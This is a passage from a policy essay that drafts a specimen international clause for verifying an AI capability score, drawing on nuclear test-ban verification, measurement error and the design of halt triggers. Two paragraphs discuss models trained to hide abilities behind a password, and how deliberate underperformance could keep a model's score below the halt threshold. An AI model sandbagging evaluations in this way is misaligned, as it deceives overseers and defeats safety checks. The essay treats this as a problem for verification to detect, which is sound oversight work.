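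Experts still dispute the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the 8 kilograms it treats as enough for a bomb. In 1995 Christopher Paine and Thomas Cochran argued that a skilled designer could make a small bomb with about 1 kilogram, and they called for an eightfold reduction in the IAEA's quantities. Plutonium is also hard to measure in a large plant. If a plant handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals. A limit on training compute, like a limit on plutonium, applies to an input, whereas an AGI score measures the finished system.

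### A specimen clause for an AGI score

The following clause uses an invented Common Test, scored from 0 to 100, with a cutoff of 90.

> 1. Both evaluators shall use the test version, harness, hardware and settings in Annex A. The parties may change Annex A only by agreement, and no change applies to a model already submitted.

This freezes the choices that can move a score by tens of points. But a harness that suits this year's models may work badly with next year's, so the annex could give the rival's evaluator 30 days to adapt the harness to each model before scoring starts. Both evaluators would then use the adapted version. The rival's evaluator is suited to this task because the rival has the strongest motive to find out everything the model can do. The test ban's commission could similarly agree to improve the verification procedures without amending the treaty.

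> 2. Each party shall write half of the tasks and deposit them under seal. On the day of the test, the parties shall jointly draw 1,000 tasks at random.

Neither government would know which of its rival's tasks would appear. However, the state with the leading model would have a reason to write very hard tasks, and its rival to write easy ones. The parties could limit this by testing all the tasks on older models and rejecting any outside an agreed range of difficulty.

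> 3. Each party shall appoint one evaluator. Each evaluator shall run the test nine times, and the score shall be the average of all 18 runs. If the two evaluators' averages differ by more than 4 points, they shall exchange records and repeat the test.

With an error of 3 points per run, each evaluator's average has an error of 1 point. The difference between the two averages has an error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, so a gap of more than 4 points would arise by chance about once in 200 tests. A gap that large would almost certainly mean the evaluators had done something differently, and they should look for the cause before anyone alleges cheating.

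> 4. The developer shall run the model in a closed facility on computers that both evaluators have inspected and sealed. Neither the model's weights nor the tasks may leave the facility before the evaluators report a score.

The 1990 protocol was a similar compromise. Inspectors could measure the shock wave but could not look inside the canister that held the bomb or bring personal computers to the test site. Both sides sealed the satellite communications equipment so that neither could open it unless the other was watching. For AI, evaluators would also have to confirm that they had the right model. They could compare a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights with that of the copy in the data centre where the developer trained it.

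Evaluators with this much access could also check whether a model is failing tests on purpose. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A little further training on good examples usually restored the ability without the password. This is encouraging, but the models were not trying to resist the further training, and a future system might.

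A closed facility does not help if the rival does not know that a model exists. CORRTEX had the same limitation, because it could measure an announced nuclear test but not detect a secret one. The clause would therefore also need a way to find large training runs, such as monitoring data centres.

> 5. If the score is 90 or more, the evaluators shall repeat the test once, within 60 days, on newly drawn tasks.

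The word "once" prevents either side from demanding more tests until it gets the result it wants. If a test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 12 independent repetitions would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### The guard band and missed crossings

> 6. The halt in article 9 shall apply only if the repeat score is 92 or more.

The extra 2 points are a guard band. If the evaluators used only one run with an error of 3 points, the guard band would have to be larger. A score that follows a bell curve exceeds its true value by more than 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time. For a system exactly at the cutoff, the required reading would therefore be

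90 + 1.645 × 3 ≈ 95

Requiring a measured score of 95 for a halt keeps false alarms near 5%, but the halt would then fail to trigger 84% of the time for a system with a true score of 92 and 63% of the time for one with a true score of 94.

Averaging the 18 runs in the specimen clause reduces the random error to 3/√18, or 0.7 points. It does not reduce the error from which tasks happened to be chosen, which both evaluators share. With 1,000 tasks and a score near 90, that error is about 1 point. The combined error is √(0.7² + 1²), or about 1.2 points, and 1.645 × 1.2 is about 2 points.

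| True score | One run, reading of 90 or more | One run, reading of 95 or more | Average of 18 runs, reading of 92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 25% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 90 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 92 | 75% | 16% | 50% |
| 94 | 91% | 37% | 95% |
| 96 | 98% | 63% | More than 99% |
| 98 | More than 99% | 84% | More than 99% |

The percentages are the chance that one round of testing shows a crossing under each rule. With the same false-alarm rate at the cutoff, 18 runs detect a system at 94 far more often than a single run does. More testing is therefore better than a wide guard band, unless the extra runs would take long enough for the developer to train another model.

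English police allow a margin for measurement error in drink-driving cases. The legal limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but police normally don't charge a driver whose reading is below 40, and they count the lower of two readings. Both practices favour the accused, which is appropriate when an error could convict an innocent driver. A government that feared catastrophe would want to favour safety instead and subtract the margin from the limit. With the clause's 18 runs, a halt at a reading of 88 would stop a system whose true score is 90 about 95% of the time, but it would also stop half of the systems whose true score is 88.

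The two positions differ in how they weigh a needless halt against a missed crossing. If a needless halt does harm F and a missed crossing does harm M, halting is worthwhile when the probability that the system has crossed the cutoff is greater than F/(F + M). A government that thinks a missed crossing is nine times as harmful as a needless halt should halt once that probability passes 10%, while one that thinks the reverse should wait until it passes 90%. The parties could therefore agree on every test result and still want different guard bands.

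These calculations don't account for bias. If deliberate underperformance lowers a model's average score from a true 96 to 88, the chance of a reported score of 92 or more is below 0.1%, and extra runs reduce it further. Bias was also the main problem in the test ban dispute, since scientists on both sides could have accepted the random error.

### Appeals and replacement tasks

> 7. A party may appeal within 14 days to a panel of three. The panel shall decide only whether the evaluators followed Annex A, and shall rule within 30 days. Any pause or halt shall continue during the appeal.

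Each party would appoint one member of the panel, and those two would choose the third. If they could not agree, an outsider would choose. Many arbitration agreements give this role to the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The panel could order a new test but could not change the cutoff or decide that a failed task was unimportant. These limits would keep it out of arguments about what intelligence is, but would also prevent it from helping if the evaluators had correctly followed a bad protocol.

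> 8. The evaluators shall retire and publish all tasks after use. New tasks may enter the pool only after three reference models have taken them and the evaluators have placed the results on the original scale.

Publishing the questions would let outsiders find faulty ones. The parties would keep the reference models unchanged and use them to check whether new tasks were harder. If the reference models averaged 85 on the old tasks and 82 on the new ones, the evaluators would add about 3 points to scores on the new tasks in that range. The adjustment would be less certain for a model that scored 92, so the parties would need reference models close to the cutoff. Both explosions in the 1988 experiment were likewise useful because they were close to the 150-kiloton limit.

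This article would be expensive to carry out. If the evaluators tested ten models a year and repeated the test for half of them, they would use 15,000 tasks a year. Each task would need an author, a reviewer and a trial on the reference models. The parties could save money by reusing some sealed tasks, but only if they were confident that nobody had copied them.

### Halt, pause or duty to consult

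> 9. At a score of 85 or more, the parties shall consult within 14 days. At 90 or more, the developer's state shall suspend all training of larger models until the evaluators report the repeat score. If the repeat score is 92 or more, the suspension shall become a halt until both parties agree in writing to end it.

The three consequences need different levels of reliability because their false alarms do different amounts of harm. Any trigger has a range of true scores for which the chance of triggering is between 5% and 95%. This range is about 3.3 times as wide as the standard error of measurement. Once negotiators decide how wide a range they can tolerate, they can work out the largest acceptable error and use the formula for the standard error to convert it into a reliability. The table assumes that scores among the tested models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tolerable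 ranges are judgements.

| Consequence | Cost of a false alarm | Tolerable uncertain range | Largest error | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt | Perhaps years of lost development | 4 points | 1.2 points | 0.99 |
| Temporary pause pending review | About two months | 10 points | 3 points | 0.91 |
| Duty to consult | A few meetings | 16 points | 5 points | 0.75 |

A single run with an error of 3 points would be accurate enough to trigger a pause, and a noisier test would be enough to trigger consultations. An automatic halt requires about as many runs as the 18 in the specimen clause.

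Under the full clause, a system exactly at the cutoff would trigger a pause half the time but a halt only about 3% of the time, because a halt requires a score of at least 90 on the first test and at least 92 on the second. A system at 94 would almost always trigger a pause and would trigger a halt about 95% of the time.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had only the mildest of these consequences. If one side suspected a breach, the two had to consult and answer inquiries, and either could withdraw with six months' notice if its supreme interests were at stake. The consultations did not prevent years of accusations, but because the treaty imposed no automatic penalty, a bad estimate never forced either country to stop testing. An automatic AI halt would be a much heavier consequence, based on a measurement with weaker scientific support, so negotiators would have good reason to start with consultations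 and pauses. They could add the halt after the two evaluators' scores had agreed for several rounds.

If the suspension ended automatically after 60 days, the state under test could try to wait it out by delaying the evaluators' visas, finding a fault in the sealed computers or disputing the random draw. Article 9 therefore keeps the suspension in force until the evaluators report. The rival would then have a reason to delay. To prevent this, the evaluator it appointed should lose its vote if it misses the deadline, and the other evaluator's nine runs should decide the result.
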